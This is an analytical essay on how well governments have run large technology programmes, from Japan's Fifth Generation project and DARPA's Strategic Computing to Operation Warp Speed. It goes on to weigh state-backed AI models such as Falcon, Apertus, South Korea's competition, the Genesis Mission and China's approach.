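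*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the investment at ¥54.15 billion and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Michard (1992) reported that the project's institute grew from about 40 researchers to about 200, including some foreign visitors. Companies lent most of the staff and expected them back within a few years, so what they learned spread through the industry, but the institute kept losing experienced people.

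MITI tried to allow for uncertainty. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the institute divided the decade into three stages, planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, and tied the budget to what the researchers had achieved. That gave officials two scheduled chances to change course. They adjusted the plan but kept logic programming at its centre.

The institute built what it had planned. Its own history called the parallel machine and its operating system the fastest in the world at processing symbols. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Bibel (1992) praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the enormous gains it made from parallel computing. But few people wanted the machines. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation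 Computer Project*, a much later press account, called the project a disastrous failure and reported that there was little demand even when MITI gave the software away.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, objected to judging the project by its sales, because they thought its purpose was publicly funded basic research to benefit the whole world. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the project made no money, but a weaker one to the complaint that its research went in the wrong direction. The project had a target for inferences per second, but faster inference turned out not to be what AI mainly lacked. Ordinary microprocessors also improved so quickly that specialised machines lost much of their advantage.

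The official evaluation was unlikely to settle the question. *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* explains that the organisers invited foreign scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it, while the Japanese participants included people from ICOT, MITI and the computer companies. Shapiro (1992), one of the foreign guests, described the workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, in which one logic-programming researcher after another praised the project and urged MITI to keep ICOT open. MITI paid for a smaller follow-on project, which ran until March 1995.

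The favourable reports need to be read with this in mind, although some of the benefits they list are plausible. Bibel's *Evaluation Report* credited the project with training hundreds of young researchers and prompting rival programmes in the United States and Europe. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought it had changed how other governments organised research, by bringing companies and universities together. He considered the original plan the most valuable part, because it built a consensus among experts and spread it through Japanese industry, and he thought the plan was as relevant in 1992 as it had been in 1982. He meant this as praise, but in a fast-moving field it is also a reason to ask what ten years of work had changed. Expert consensus also makes it harder to get funding for different ideas, and the experts of 1982 had agreed on an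 approach that did not lead to modern AI.

### Strategic Computing

The Japanese plan alarmed the US Congress, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, used the alarm to get money for its own programme. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (October 1983), proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Roland and Shiman's history, also called *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history, gave Roland and Shiman incomplete access to its records and then withdrew the funding, so they had inside knowledge and little reason to flatter the agency.

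Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper sold the programme to Washington with different ideas of what it was. Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured a pyramid in which better chips would make better computers possible, better computers would run better AI software, and machine intelligence would emerge at the top. He wanted to fund the lower layers and see where they led. Cooper, his boss, wanted products with deadlines. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that Kahn thought it largely futile to name applications in advance, while Cooper understood that Washington would not fund the programme without them. DARPA therefore promised each service an application. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the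 Army. The published plan contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable, and nobody resolved the conflict between them.

The robotic vehicle suffered most from the timetable. The defence contractor Martin Marietta had to show an eight-ton vehicle driving itself faster and further at regular public demonstrations, before the research on computer vision was ready. Its cameras mistook dirt on the tarmac for the edge of the road, and low autumn sun on polished pebbles also caused errors. Engineers therefore built whatever would pass the next demonstration. One program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so its makers could not test it in a car park. University researchers were also supposed to use the vehicle for experiments, but the contractor was usually preparing it for the next demonstration. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got permission to build their own robotic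 van instead.

The vehicle passed its test in November 1987, averaging 14 kilometres an hour against a target of 10. A review panel met the next day, and a computer-vision researcher on it complained that the demonstrations had little to do with the real state of the technology. DARPA stopped developing the vehicle soon afterwards and cancelled the project in April 1988. The Army, its supposed customer, had never shown much interest. The cheaper van continued to improve, and similar work later contributed to the DARPA races that helped start the self-driving car industry.

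Other parts of the programme did better. In 1987, a Carnegie Mellon speech recognition system with a 1,000-word vocabulary was 95% accurate, but took ten times as long to process speech as the speaker took to say it. By late 1989 it had almost the same accuracy at nearly the speed of speech. Charles Wayne, who managed this work, gave every research team the same recordings and compared their results once a year. In another part of the programme, the Navy tested early versions of its software at its Pacific headquarters and asked for changes. The finished system did in 90 minutes a job that had taken staff 15 hours.

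Roland and Shiman counted at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the whole programme. Most of the original leaders, including Kahn and Cooper, had left by the end of 1985, when 92 projects were under way at 60 institutions. DARPA had seven directors over the decade, one of them acting. Each new manager of the computing office had his own theory of research. Jack Schwartz, who took over in 1987, thought AI researchers had run out of new ideas and compared their efforts to rowing to the Moon. He cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million in two years and put what money he could into parallel computers.

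Budget cuts added to the confusion. The manager in charge of computer designs had hoped for $40 million in 1986 and got $24 million. In 1987 his budget fell to $20 million, just as the first machines were ready for researchers to try. Some of the military projects never received the parallel computers their plans depended on.

By 1993 DARPA had quietly stopped describing machine intelligence as the goal and was talking about high-performance computing instead. Congress never asked for an account of what the $1 billion had achieved. Some of the money was well spent. It helped establish parallel computing, which all frontier AI now uses, and paid for a service that turned students' chip designs into real chips. Military planners used one of the programme's systems to organise transport for the Gulf War. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, repeats a claim by DARPA's director at the time that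 the system repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but even a much smaller saving would have been worthwhile.

Roland and Shiman concluded that the programme failed "for want of connection". Its parts were supposed to work together, but researchers were still inventing them, and nobody could plan how to connect parts that might never exist. The review blamed technology more than management. DARPA got the powerful computers it wanted, but expert systems, programs built from thousands of hand-written rules, could not make good use of them, and no reorganisation would have fixed that. The evidence mostly supports this, since expert systems did not succeed later even on computers thousands of times faster. But managers chose to rely heavily on one unproven method, and they discounted neural networks, the method behind today's frontier models.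 Good researchers discounted them for respectable reasons, but if the government had been the only funder, that mistake could have delayed the field for years.

DARPA missed another opportunity by keeping computer networks out of the programme at first, partly because the networks' manager wanted to avoid the political attention. Bowen pointed out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no financial support. This comparison slightly understates the funding the web depended on, because the web ran on an internet that DARPA had paid to develop earlier.

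### Operation Warp Speed

When the US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, much of the science was already done. Researchers had worked on vaccines for related viruses for years, and Chinese scientists had published the new virus's genetic sequence in January. The government backed six vaccines that used three technologies. It also risked wasting money by paying companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, because this would save months if they did.

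The companies kept control of their research. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but in July it received a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Regulators authorised it on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Of the other four candidates, two later reached Americans and two did not.

Distribution went less well. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people in December, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by the end of the month, partly because state health departments had little money for giving injections. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, roughly a third of what they were due to supply by the end of March. The programme had concentrated on the drug companies, but vaccination depended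 on organisations it did not run.

### Which conditions made the difference

Six features of the successful programmes might explain why they worked.

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Soviet copying | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a poor one | In some parts | Yes |
| One accountable chief | Yes | No | Yes, for research | No | Two |
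| Work by existing organisations | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel bets | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guaranteed buyer | Yes | Yes | No | In some parts | Yes |
| Freedom from ordinary procurement | Yes | Not comparable | Partly | Largely | Largely |

Having a checkable goal comes closest to separating the programmes that succeeded from those that failed. Within Strategic Computing, speech researchers who shared a test made steadier progress than engineers preparing vision systems for public demonstrations, though speech may have been the easier problem. Japan's experience also shows that researchers can meet a precise target and still achieve little if the target measures the wrong thing.

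A programme can succeed without a single chief like Groves, and having one does not ensure success. Warp Speed succeeded with two heads. Fuchi ran the Japanese research for a decade without the changes of leadership that disrupted Strategic Computing, but his steady leadership kept his institute on a mistaken course. Someone needs the authority to drop a failing approach quickly, as Los Alamos did in 1944, and the willingness to use it.

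Every programme relied on existing organisations to some extent, so this doesn't distinguish them. It probably saved time in 1942 and 2020, when companies already knew how to build factories. Martin Marietta was also experienced, but nobody yet knew how to make a computer recognise a road.

Backing several approaches at once is valuable when only one has to work. If four approaches each have an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 94%, while the chance that all four work is 6%. Warp Speed came close to needing only one success, since one good vaccine would have justified the programme. Strategic Computing was closer to needing them all, because an intelligent robot required the chips, the computers, the software and the vision system together. DARPA backed several projects in each area, which improved the odds of getting every part, but many of the parts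 were incompatible.

A guaranteed buyer helped when the buyer could also refuse a poor product. Pfizer would have received nothing for a vaccine that failed. The Navy shaped software it intended to use, whereas the Army never wanted the vehicle DARPA was building for it. Soviet factories also had guaranteed buyers, but those buyers had to take whatever the plan gave them and could do little about poor machines.

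Freedom from ordinary purchasing rules let Groves and the managers of Warp Speed sign contracts quickly. DARPA's managers also had unusual freedom to choose projects, so such freedom can't be enough for a programme to succeed. DARPA's freedom also had limits. Roland and Shiman needed eight months to negotiate their own contract with the agency, and concluded that it had handed much of its bureaucracy to outside organisations.

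Only the Manhattan Project met all six conditions, and Warp Speed came close. Two clear successes are too few to show which of the six mattered. In both cases the basic science was also nearly ready, which was not the officials' doing. Roland and Shiman likewise thought planners could manage the Moon landings because every component was available or within reach. The review of their book argued that an agency like DARPA does best when it finds technologies that are about to mature and helps them along. If that is right, some of the six conditions may be results of mature science as much as causes of success, since it is much easier to set a checkable goal once scientists know roughly what is possible.

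### Why famous cases mislead

People remember the Manhattan Project because it worked. Anyone who studies only famous successes will find strong leaders and generous budgets, but may not notice that failed programmes had them too. Almost nobody now proposes the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, for example, as a model for AI. Congress created it in 1980 to help private companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. It had a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, several competing technologies, and the power to guarantee prices. Oil became cheap, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986, when it was still far from its target.

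An agency can also fail often and still deserve a reputation for brilliance. Roland and Shiman suggested that DARPA might fail in 85% of its attempts. At that rate, an agency that started a hundred projects would still have fifteen successes on which to build its reputation. Accepting that failure rate can be sensible when each project is cheap and a success is worth a great deal, but it is much harder to justify when hundreds of billions of dollars go into one project.

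This problem affects comparisons within a programme less, because nobody chose them for being famous. We can therefore learn more about the value of a committed user by comparing the Navy's software with the Army's vehicle than by making another comparison with Los Alamos.

### Counting inventions instead of choosing them

To avoid cherry-picking, an exploratory study on the Effective Altruism Forum used a list of important technologies from 1880 to 2023, compiled by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways. The technologies were chosen because they resemble AGI in some way, and include the car, the electronic computer, the laser and the first synthetic virus. The study counted those for which the US government had been able to make at least half of the important decisions about development and use just before the first success. It used fractions when several groups shared an invention, so the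 computer counted as one-third.

The government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 cases, or 28%. The share varied with the circumstances.

| Group of technologies | Cases | Controlled by the US government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During the world wars or the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| At other times | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Cost over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
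| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The study gets 31% when it counts each of the expensive cases three times, on the view that AGI would probably resemble them. In its illustrative scenarios for the years ahead, the figure is 20% if the world stays mostly peaceful and 30% in a cold war between the United States and China. The study does not present any of these figures as a forecast, because they leave out everything specific to AI and to today's government.

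There are also too few cases to support fine distinctions. The 27.5 cases aren't a random sample, but even if they were, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15% and 47%. The gap between wartime and peacetime would disappear if the government had controlled two or three fewer wartime inventions. The list also omits some obvious candidates, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and does not date inventions consistently.

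The study counted everyone on the Manhattan Project as a government worker, including people employed by companies and universities. On that basis, its figures suggest that the government completed about 6 of its 7.7 inventions in-house and used contractors for only 1.7. Classifying those people as contractors would make contractors look more important.

The study also covers only inventions that succeeded and records who controlled them, so it doesn't measure how competently governments do this work. That would require looking at all of governments' attempts and counting how often they succeeded. The intelligent machines that Strategic Computing and Japan's programme tried to build would not appear in a list of inventions, because neither programme succeeded in building them. The study is still evidence against the claim that state control of a major technology would be bizarre or unprecedented,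 since even the low end of that range is about one case in seven.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test explosion. Developers use many tests, but each covers only some abilities, and once a model passes a test, they soon need a harder one. Chessen and Martell therefore rejected the Manhattan Project as a template. They argued that AGI would be a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields, and that a country would gain more by spreading it through the economy than by keeping it secret as a "wonder weapon". They preferred the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian.

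Apollo was more open, but it also had an unusually clear goal, to land a man on the Moon and bring him back by the end of the 1960s. The programme Chessen and Martell proposed has at least seven aims, among them better schools and health care, new kinds of AI research, a national data system, more electricity and diplomacy with China. Its structure looks closer to that of Strategic Computing, which also tried to advance a whole field at once, than to Apollo's. A government could reduce the risk of one failure holding up the rest by giving each aim its own budget, manager and annual test.

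AI research also moves too fast for the Japanese timetable. Officials who can revise their plan only twice in ten years will miss several generations of models between revisions. Stephen Squires, who managed computer designs for Strategic Computing and later ran its parent office, used a more suitable method, giving small sums to many promising ideas and larger sums only to those that kept working as they grew. Private developers do much the same when they test ideas on small models first. A state would have difficulty ending funding for projects. Squires's method depended heavily on his own judgement, and Roland and Shiman reported that he eventually lost control of the office for playing favourites.

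Because the leading AI developers already exist, Warp Speed is a more useful precedent than Los Alamos for some purposes. A government could, for example, promise to buy a system that finds and repairs faults in power-grid software, and pay only if it passed tests that the developer had not seen. Several companies could compete, and officials would not have to choose their methods. But a guaranteed order changes a company's behaviour most when the company doubts that anyone will buy its product, as vaccine makers had reason to doubt in early 2020. AI developers have less reason to doubt that general models will sell, so the government would get the most for its money by ordering systems that companies have too little commercial reason to build.

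Warp Speed produced its vaccines within a year, and the Manhattan Project tested its bomb less than three years after Groves's appointment. Staying at the frontier of AI would take much longer, and the two programmes that lasted a decade have a poorer record. However, Roland and Shiman found that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during Strategic Computing. They credited this partly to the programme, and also to chip and computer manufacturers, Microsoft, and an entertainment industry that wanted better graphics.

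## What state-backed AI developers have built

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, several governments have paid for general-purpose AI models of their own. These models are more direct evidence of a state's ability to develop AI than vaccines or bombs are, although most of the programmes have been tiny.

### Four small programmes

Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The institute rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips from Amazon and used about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at a rough commercial price of $2 an hour. The technical paper has only 14 authors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Falcon scored about 70%, level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but 16 points below GPT-4. The government promised the project $300 million in 2024, but by then several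 of the main researchers had left to start a company. The institute's later models have been much smaller. In January 2026 one scored 16 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, when the best American model scored about 50.

Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Switzerland's Apertus and released it in September 2025. The state paid the researchers and owned the Alps supercomputer they used, while the universities chose the research. The researchers trained the larger of two versions on up to 4,096 of Alps's Nvidia chips. The initiative behind Apertus had about 20 million francs of central funding, apart from computing time, and about 100 people signed the technical report. The team set itself unusual constraints, publishing its data and methods, leaving out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, and covering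 more than 1,000 languages. Apertus scored about 70% on MMLU, as Falcon had two years earlier.

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to compete in building AI models and promised them about 530 billion won ($390 million), mostly as computing time, data and help with hiring. Teams without their own computers started with roughly 500 to 1,000 Nvidia chips each. The companies employ the researchers and choose the designs, while officials review the results about every six months and drop the weakest teams. In January 2026 they dropped two, including Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the rules required a Korean design. Officials later let in a replacement team.

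The ministry's target was 95% of the performance of the best foreign models, and how close a team is depends on the test. LG's K-EXAONE, the leading entry in January, scored 79% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 92%, so K-EXAONE reached 86% of its score. On the Artificial Analysis index, K-EXAONE scored 32, about 64% of the best American result.

India gives its start-ups cheap access to chips. Its government approved a five-year AI programme of about $1.25 billion in 2024, and a year later it chose Sarvam AI to build a national model. Sarvam got 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months and a subsidy of about $12 million. The company's own staff do the research. Its first release in 2025 adapted a French model and attracted little interest. In February 2026 it presented Sarvam 105B, which it had trained from scratch. The model scored 79% on GPQA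 Diamond, compared with 94% for Google's newest model that month.

One way to put the four on a single scale is to ask when OpenAI had first released a model with the same score.

| Model and release | Score | Best private score at the time | OpenAI model with a similar score | Lag at release | Lag of the same model in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 70% (MMLU) | 86% | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 10 months | 4 years |
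| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 70% (MMLU) | about 92% | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | nearly 3 years | 4 years |
| K-EXAONE, January 2026 | 79% (GPQA Diamond) | 92% | o3-mini, January 2025 | 1 year | nearly 2 years |
| Sarvam 105B, February 2026 | 79% (GPQA Diamond) | 94% | o3-mini, January 2025 | 13 months | nearly 2 years |

The last column excludes successor models, which may have done better. Developers report most of these scores themselves, and a model can do well on an exam but badly at long practical tasks, as K-EXAONE's lower index score suggests. Even so, the two programmes that subsidised companies came closer to the frontier than the Swiss universities did. The Swiss aimed instead to build a model that anyone could inspect and reuse, and they did that well.

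### The Genesis Mission

The United States has the largest programme of this kind, at least on paper. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, comparing it to the Manhattan Project and putting the Department of Energy in charge (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). He gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show a shared computing platform working on one of them. The platform was to combine supercomputers, federal datasets, AI agents and "domain-specific foundation models", each built for a single field such as materials or biology. Every task depended on money that Congress had yet to provide.

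The Department of Energy counts all 17 of its national laboratories as participants in the Genesis Mission, along with five nuclear weapons plants and sites. By November 2026, about 70 organisations had joined the programme's consortium, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had offered $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) put the Pentagon's share at over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.

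These promises total about $7.5 billion, some of it in kind and some of it for later years. Anthropic alone spent more than that on computing in the first half of 2026.

Several of the computers are late or still only planned. Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the one that has opened. It has more than 4,000 AMD chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Its top speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses equals that of about 10,000 H100s, or 0.6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Genesis gets half of its computing time and AMD gets the rest. Lux is the first of two machines in a deal worth $1 billion (Tom's Hardware, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, 2026). The second, Discovery, is due in 2028.

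Equinox, a larger machine than Lux, should have come first. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, ordered it with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* (2025) gave its delivery date as the first half of 2026. Yet in November Oak Ridge described Lux as the first major addition to the department's computing for Genesis, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). This implies that Equinox was not yet in service.

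Solstice would be ten times the size of Equinox. Argonne National Laboratory promised that it would have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to roughly 230,000 H100s, but gave no date in *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Nine months after the first announcements, the laboratory was asking companies how to finance a centre of the same size. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reported that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. Two more machines are scheduled to reach Los Alamos in 2027 and 2028, according to Bennet (2026) in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

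Officials met the deadline for the Genesis Mission platform with a month to spare. They showed it in a pre-recorded video at a summit in Washington on 22 July, after several delays that day. Some of the audience were disappointed, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. A researcher can sign in once, choose a frontier model, and connect it to laboratory data and simulation software without waiting for a purchase order. Tourassi, who runs computing at Oak Ridge, said the single sign-on had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one. This work is useful, and a government has to do it itself because no company could make 17 laboratories share a login.

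By November the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. The largest award announced in July was $60 million over three years to speed up nuclear plant construction.

Genesis applies frontier models rather than building them, and the most capable models on its platform belong to private companies. The order defines the mission as accelerating "the application of AI" to science. Genesis's director, Darío Gil, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people concentrate too much on the AI, when the point is "AI for something".

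The closest thing to an exception is Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific computing whose weights anyone will be able to download. Arcee AI (2026), the small American company building it, announced that it would find the chips, prepare the data and do all the training. The national laboratories supply scientific material, write the tests and judge the results. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department was still collecting contributions in August and planned a new round about every three months. Government scientists will learn a lot about specifying and checking a model this way, but very little about training one.

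Money is the other constraint. Congress rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. The Senate's draft bill offered at most about $468 million for Genesis, and in late November the department was still running on a stopgap law. "We are limited by funding," Gil told FedScoop. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* found that most of the money for the early awards came out of the department's regular budget, which helps explain why scientists suspected Gil's office of taking funds from other research. Gil denied this in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

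Officials will also struggle to show what the programme has achieved, as Strategic Computing's managers did. Its goal is to double the productivity of about $1 trillion of annual American research within a decade. Gil and two laboratory directors declined to name a single result that would count as success, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

### What the Chinese state does and what companies decide

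China is the most important comparison because it has a capable state and developers close to the frontier. The developers' success can't simply be credited to the state, because private companies built the leading Chinese open-weight models (those that anyone can download). Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) lists three of these companies' models, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM, as the worldwide open-weight frontrunners.

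The Chinese state owns laboratories and companies that work on AI, but they haven't led. In June 2021 the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with ten times as many weights as OpenAI's GPT-3, and for a while state laboratories looked likely to lead. Founders of both Z.ai and Moonshot had worked on the project, so the state had paid to train people who later succeeded elsewhere. China Telecom, a state-owned operator that made 93.5 billion yuan (about $13 billion) of capital investments in 2024, trained a very large model that year using only Chinese chips, but the company is not among the leading developers either.

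The Chinese state usually owns a small stake in private developers, or none. Government-linked funds own 1% of subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the ByteDance stake comes with a board seat. Funds belonging to several cities invested in Z.ai in 2025. DeepSeek had no state investor when it became well known, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company with profits from his hedge fund.

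The Chinese government puts much more public money into the chips, electricity and computing time that AI developers need than into the developers themselves. The third round of its semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, and local governments offer cheap electricity and vouchers for computing time. A national AI investment fund announced in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan. In 2025, Alibaba alone planned to spend more than six times that amount, 380 billion yuan, on cloud computing and AI over three years.

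China's restrictions fall mostly on products and foreign deals. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots, submit them for security review and keep their answers politically acceptable. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some humanlike AI characters because of new rules. In January 2026, the commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore.

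Chinese officials give their most direct orders about chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek's engineers couldn't complete a successful training run, even with Huawei's staff on site, and went back to Nvidia, which delayed the model. A month later the internet regulator told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. These instructions may make sense for a country that expects Washington to cut off its supply of chips. But when officials make technical choices to support a domestic chip industry, they can set back a laboratory that wants to build the best model, as happened with DeepSeek.

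Developers still make most of the core research decisions, including model design, training data, experiments, hiring, and whether to publish the weights. DeepSeek became known for designing an efficient model and releasing it for free, and there is no good evidence that anyone in government told it to do either.

Chinese models still trail American ones. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that they had been behind the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In late September Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its newest open-weight model, compared with 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis has revised the index, so these scores can't be compared with January's. American limits on chip exports account for some of the gap, but nobody has separated their effect from that of Beijing's own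 policies.

Beijing is tightening its control over AI developers, but so far it has controlled where people and technology go rather than the research itself. It has given orders about chips, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Under direct control, officials would appoint research directors, pool the companies' chips or merge the developers. None of the measures described here does this, although Beijing has had ample power to try if it believed it could run these laboratories better than their founders.

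The Chinese state builds excellent traditional supercomputers. LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, has led the TOP500 list since June 2026, with 2.2 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) against 1.8 for the American government's El Capitan. The list ranks machines on the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use for simulations, and AI companies seldom enter theirs. Still, both governments can evidently commission a very complicated machine when there is a standard test of whether it works.

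### Leicht's Moonshot

In *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated what it would take for medium-sized states to reach the frontier together. He wrote it just after Washington put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which cut off allied users as a side effect. He reasoned that if frontier AI confers decisive power and America can't be relied on to share it, a state without its own frontier model is at the mercy of those who have one.

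No single medium-sized state could afford such a project or withstand American pressure, so he proposed a coalition. The European Union, Canada and Australia would start it. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation to join, because he doubted they would risk their relations with Washington. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand could cooperate.

About seven founders of proven talent would run a new company, structured like today's leading developers because he thought there was no time to experiment with another structure. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company but take no part in technical decisions. The public would carry the early risk and own the shares, as European governments once did with Airbus. A member that left early would lose what it had put in.

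He put the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, and his separate estimates add up to about that.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation for voters, industries and host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| About half of the existing AI companies in these countries | $25 billion |
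| Rented chips and public supercomputers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht warned that his figures for chips might be far off, and they do look low. His three million Blackwells equal about 7 million H100s. OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and if its fleet kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 7 million by the middle of 2027, long before a four-year building programme could finish. Leicht expected the project to need fewer chips because it would have few customers at first. But even if OpenAI keeps using half of its fleet to serve customers, the other half would reach 7 million early in 2028. His planned number of chips would be enough only if growth at the frontier slows sharply. The staff budget, by contrast,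 is generous. He allowed $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives, $5–8 million a year, four years' pay would total less than $5 billion.

He worried more about chips than money, because the chips would have to come from Nvidia and the US government could block the sale. His answer was a "coercion shield". If the US blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold things that American chipmaking needs, above all ASML's lithography machines. He hoped that Nvidia would then lobby on the project's behalf. He called the shield a highly risky bet, since it would use up leverage that Europe might want for something else. It would also be weaker without South Korea and its memory makers.

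The project would face other obstacles. Washington could offer one member a private deal. American laboratories are becoming more secretive, so the project would learn fewer of their methods each year by hiring their former staff. It would depend on American coding agents until it had good ones of its own. Voters who fear AI may not want to fund its development. He thought the project could produce a frontier model about two years after its launch, but the model would stay at the frontier for about three months. The governments would then have to keep subsidising the company, and perhaps push their own businesses to buy from it.

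Leicht offered two readings of the essay, as a plan for governments that have the will, or as a *reductio ad absurdum* showing that the idea fails because of what it would require. He did not quite choose between them. He predicted that none of this will happen and preferred to negotiate for access, but he ended by asking whether serious governments wouldn't launch the project anyway.

The essay is more convincing as the second. The members would have to agree on sites, founders and spending, and keep agreeing through several elections while their most important ally tried to divide them. The emergency behind it also passed quickly, although Washington could impose the controls again.

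Leicht is less convincing when he argues that a national developer that trails the frontier solves nothing. He reasons that if America shares its models, other states can import them, and if it doesn't, a second-best model won't be good enough. This leaves out the most likely case, in which access is usually available but sometimes interrupted. A model a year behind the frontier would keep a ministry or a hospital working through an interruption, and South Korea's whole competition costs less than a thousandth as much as Leicht's project.

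### States with comparable resources

None of these programmes shows what a state could do with a frontier budget. South Korea's $390 million would have paid for about eight days of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. When a programme that small produces a weak model, nobody can tell how much of the weakness comes from poor management.

A fairer comparison is between public and private programmes that used similar resources, such as Falcon 180B and the largest version of Llama 2. Meta released Llama 2 two months before Falcon 180B and trained its largest version with about 1.7 million hours on the same kind of chip. Abu Dhabi's institute used four times as many hours to train Falcon 180B, which scored about two points higher on MMLU.

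Apertus allows another comparison, with DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024. A standard estimate of the calculations in a training run is six times the number of active weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion fragments, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. By this estimate, the Swiss did nearly twice as much calculation as DeepSeek. They released their model nine months later, yet it scored about 70% on MMLU, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-V3.

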